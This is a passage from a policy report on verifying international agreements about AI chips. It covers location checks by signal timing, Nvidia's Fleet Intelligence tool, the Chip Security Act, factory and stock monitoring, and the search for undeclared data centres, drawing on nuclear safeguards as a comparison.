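Chips that the owner says have been destroyed are a bigger problem. At a failure rate of 1 percent a year, owners would write off 200,000 chips annually, and without checks nobody would notice 10,000 working ones among them. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction of old chips, or that owners be required to store them until they are obsolete. If owners stored them, inspectors could test a year's write-offs by examining about 60 of the 200,000 chips. They would have to identify these chips physically,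 because dead chips can't produce signatures.

### Checking locations from a distance

Chips that report their location could reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 100 km from the server. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. Several servers in different places can narrow the location.

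Nvidia introduced a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use the tool. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that customers use it to prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the US Commerce Department uses the records in its audits. Nvidia also checks customers' sites after shipment.

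The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia hasn't said what share of its chips that is, or when the new requirement starts. But Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so 100,000 would be about 1.4 percent of those. The covered chips are also not a random sample, because until now customers could choose whether to use the tool, and smugglers had no reason to use it.

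Voltgrid News also reports several technical limits. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from most of China but not one data centre from its neighbour. The checks also don't show who is using a chip, and the user might be renting it from another country. Nvidia says it supports the signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The news site Tech Times adds that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

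False alarms could be a serious burden when every chip reports. If 20 million chips reported once a day and one report in 10,000 gave a wrong location, inspectors would face 2,000 false alarms a day. They would miss a gradual loss if they investigated only when reports from many chips at one site changed at once. At the 1 percent annual failure rate used above, about 550 chips a day would go silent for ordinary reasons. A thief who took 28 a day would have 10,000 within a year without adding much to the number of silent chips, so someone would still have to inspect those chips in person.

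### US law in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some kind of check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into China.

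The industry has been inconsistent about whether chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require its own tool suggests that at least part of the technology works.

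The bill has several weaknesses as a way of verifying a stock of chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location signals and "periodic" audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. He is right about the wording, although nothing in the quoted text prevents the department from choosing sites at random.

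Rehman also criticises the deadline, which would give the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. If the world's stock grew from 20 to 50 million chips in that year, 30 million would leave the factory before the rule applied.

The rule would also cover only chips that go to foreign countries or change hands there. It could make smuggling riskier, but it wouldn't produce a count of the chips in the United States, which any agreement with China would need.

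Some of the burden would fall on honest buyers. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a reseller with customers in Malaysia complains that new US rules on remote access to chips add another layer of compliance for companies that have already passed background checks. The reseller would still adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval.

### Getting new chips into the register

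Verifiers can use a sample to confirm that a declaration is true of the chips it lists, but not that it lists every chip. To make sure that new chips enter the register, they would have to monitor the factories that make them. There are few of these factories, which is a considerable advantage over nuclear material. Baker notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated, while uranium sources and nuclear facilities are relatively decentralised.

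Baker considers three ways in which a state could make chips secretly, and proposes checks for each:

| Method | Checks |
|---|---|
| A declared factory reports too few chips | Instruments on the machines, records of materials bought, monitoring of everything that leaves the site |
| A declared factory runs extra machines | Inspections, comparison of the building with its declared design, monitoring of deliveries |
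| A secret factory | Satellite images, sales records of equipment suppliers, inspections of suspicious sites |

Some of the bulk-measurement problem remains inside the factory. In the earlier example of 100,000 wafers with 60 dies each and two dies to a chip, a plant that declares a yield of 70 percent when the true figure is 71 percent can make 30,000 unrecorded chips. Understating yield could then hide diverted chips, just as overstating waste can hide diverted material at a reprocessing plant. Inspectors would need to count the rejected dies and the packaged chips instead of relying on an average yield, and make sure the rejects are destroyed.

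This is feasible in principle, since dies are solid objects and the factory already tests them individually. But factories treat their yields as trade secrets, and the work would have to continue at the packaging plants, where good dies become finished chips. Baker's low estimate of inspection costs also assumes that inspectors can verify production without interrupting it. If they can't, Baker says, costs could be much higher.

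The factories' owners would also have to cooperate. Monitoring in Taiwan would cover most of the world's advanced chips but none of those China makes for itself.

### Chips that already exist

Production monitoring does not cover chips that left the factory before it began. Scher and Thiergart propose a starting count based on states' own reports. Inspectors would then confirm it by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to ensure that none leave. They say governments could begin these inspections immediately, because the work requires access but no new technology.

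The hard part is knowing whether the starting count is complete. Suppose states declare 19.5 million H100-equivalents and inspectors find every one, but the production estimate is 20 million with a standard error of 1 million. The difference of 500,000 is half a standard error, so it could easily come from error in the estimate. It could also be 50 secret clusters of 10,000 chips each. More accurate inspections would not show which explanation is right, because all the uncertainty is in the estimate.

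Manufacturers' sales records could narrow the gap considerably. A list of the serial numbers that Nvidia has shipped would provide a count of those chips rather than an estimate, and investigators could match it against the chips that states declare to identify each missing one. However, some of the missing chips would have been scrapped or resold several times, and companies might no longer have the paperwork to show where they went.

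The problem shrinks slowly with time. If chips last three to six years, most of an unregistered stock will be out of service after six. Its share of the total will also fall as the total grows. A million hidden H100-equivalents would be 5 percent of a stock of 20 million but less than 1 percent of 125 million. While they last, the hidden chips could still do as much computing as before, and better algorithms could make that computing more useful. A state that wanted a secret reserve would do best to set it aside before the first count, which is a reason to start registering chips before anyone negotiates a treaty.

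### Looking for undeclared sites

Verifiers can also look for buildings that house chips missing from the register. Large sites are conspicuous because they use so much power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the same chips were split among 100 buildings, each would draw about 70 kilowatts, which is much harder to notice.

Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking chips and searching for data centres, but they favour tracking chips. They expect developers to become increasingly able to train one model across many sites, so several groups of about 5,000 chips could do the work of one large data centre. Harack and colleagues make the same pessimistic assumption and conclude that verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

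*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate problem from checking how known sites are used. It suggests finding them partly through staff interviews, national intelligence agencies, and programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers. States could set up much of this with little preparation, but how well it would work is unclear because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The paper considers satellite images a less reliable supplement.

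Their technical proposals include security features in chips and devices that monitor the traffic between them. They believe a state could probably get around these until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues similarly say that nobody can yet verify rules on what data centres may compute, but that this could become possible after about five years of serious effort. Counting chips is a more modest goal and needs less of this technology.

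The nuclear record suggests that undeclared sites deserve at least as much attention as declared stocks. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, though the accounts of a large plant might not have revealed an attempt. The IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to find secret ones. Baker lists four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. It acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and it had exceptional powers in Iraq after the Gulf War.

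Enrichment scatters characteristic particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, which helps them find secret plants. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, so tips would matter even more in a search for chips, but they are useful only if inspectors can follow them up. Under its older agreements, the IAEA could request a special inspection of a suspicious site, but in practice it needed credible evidence of a violation first and seldom asked. Many states later accepted an additional protocol that made such visits much easier. A chip agreement would need similar rights from the start, because a state could move chips out of a building far more quickly than it could dismantle a reactor.
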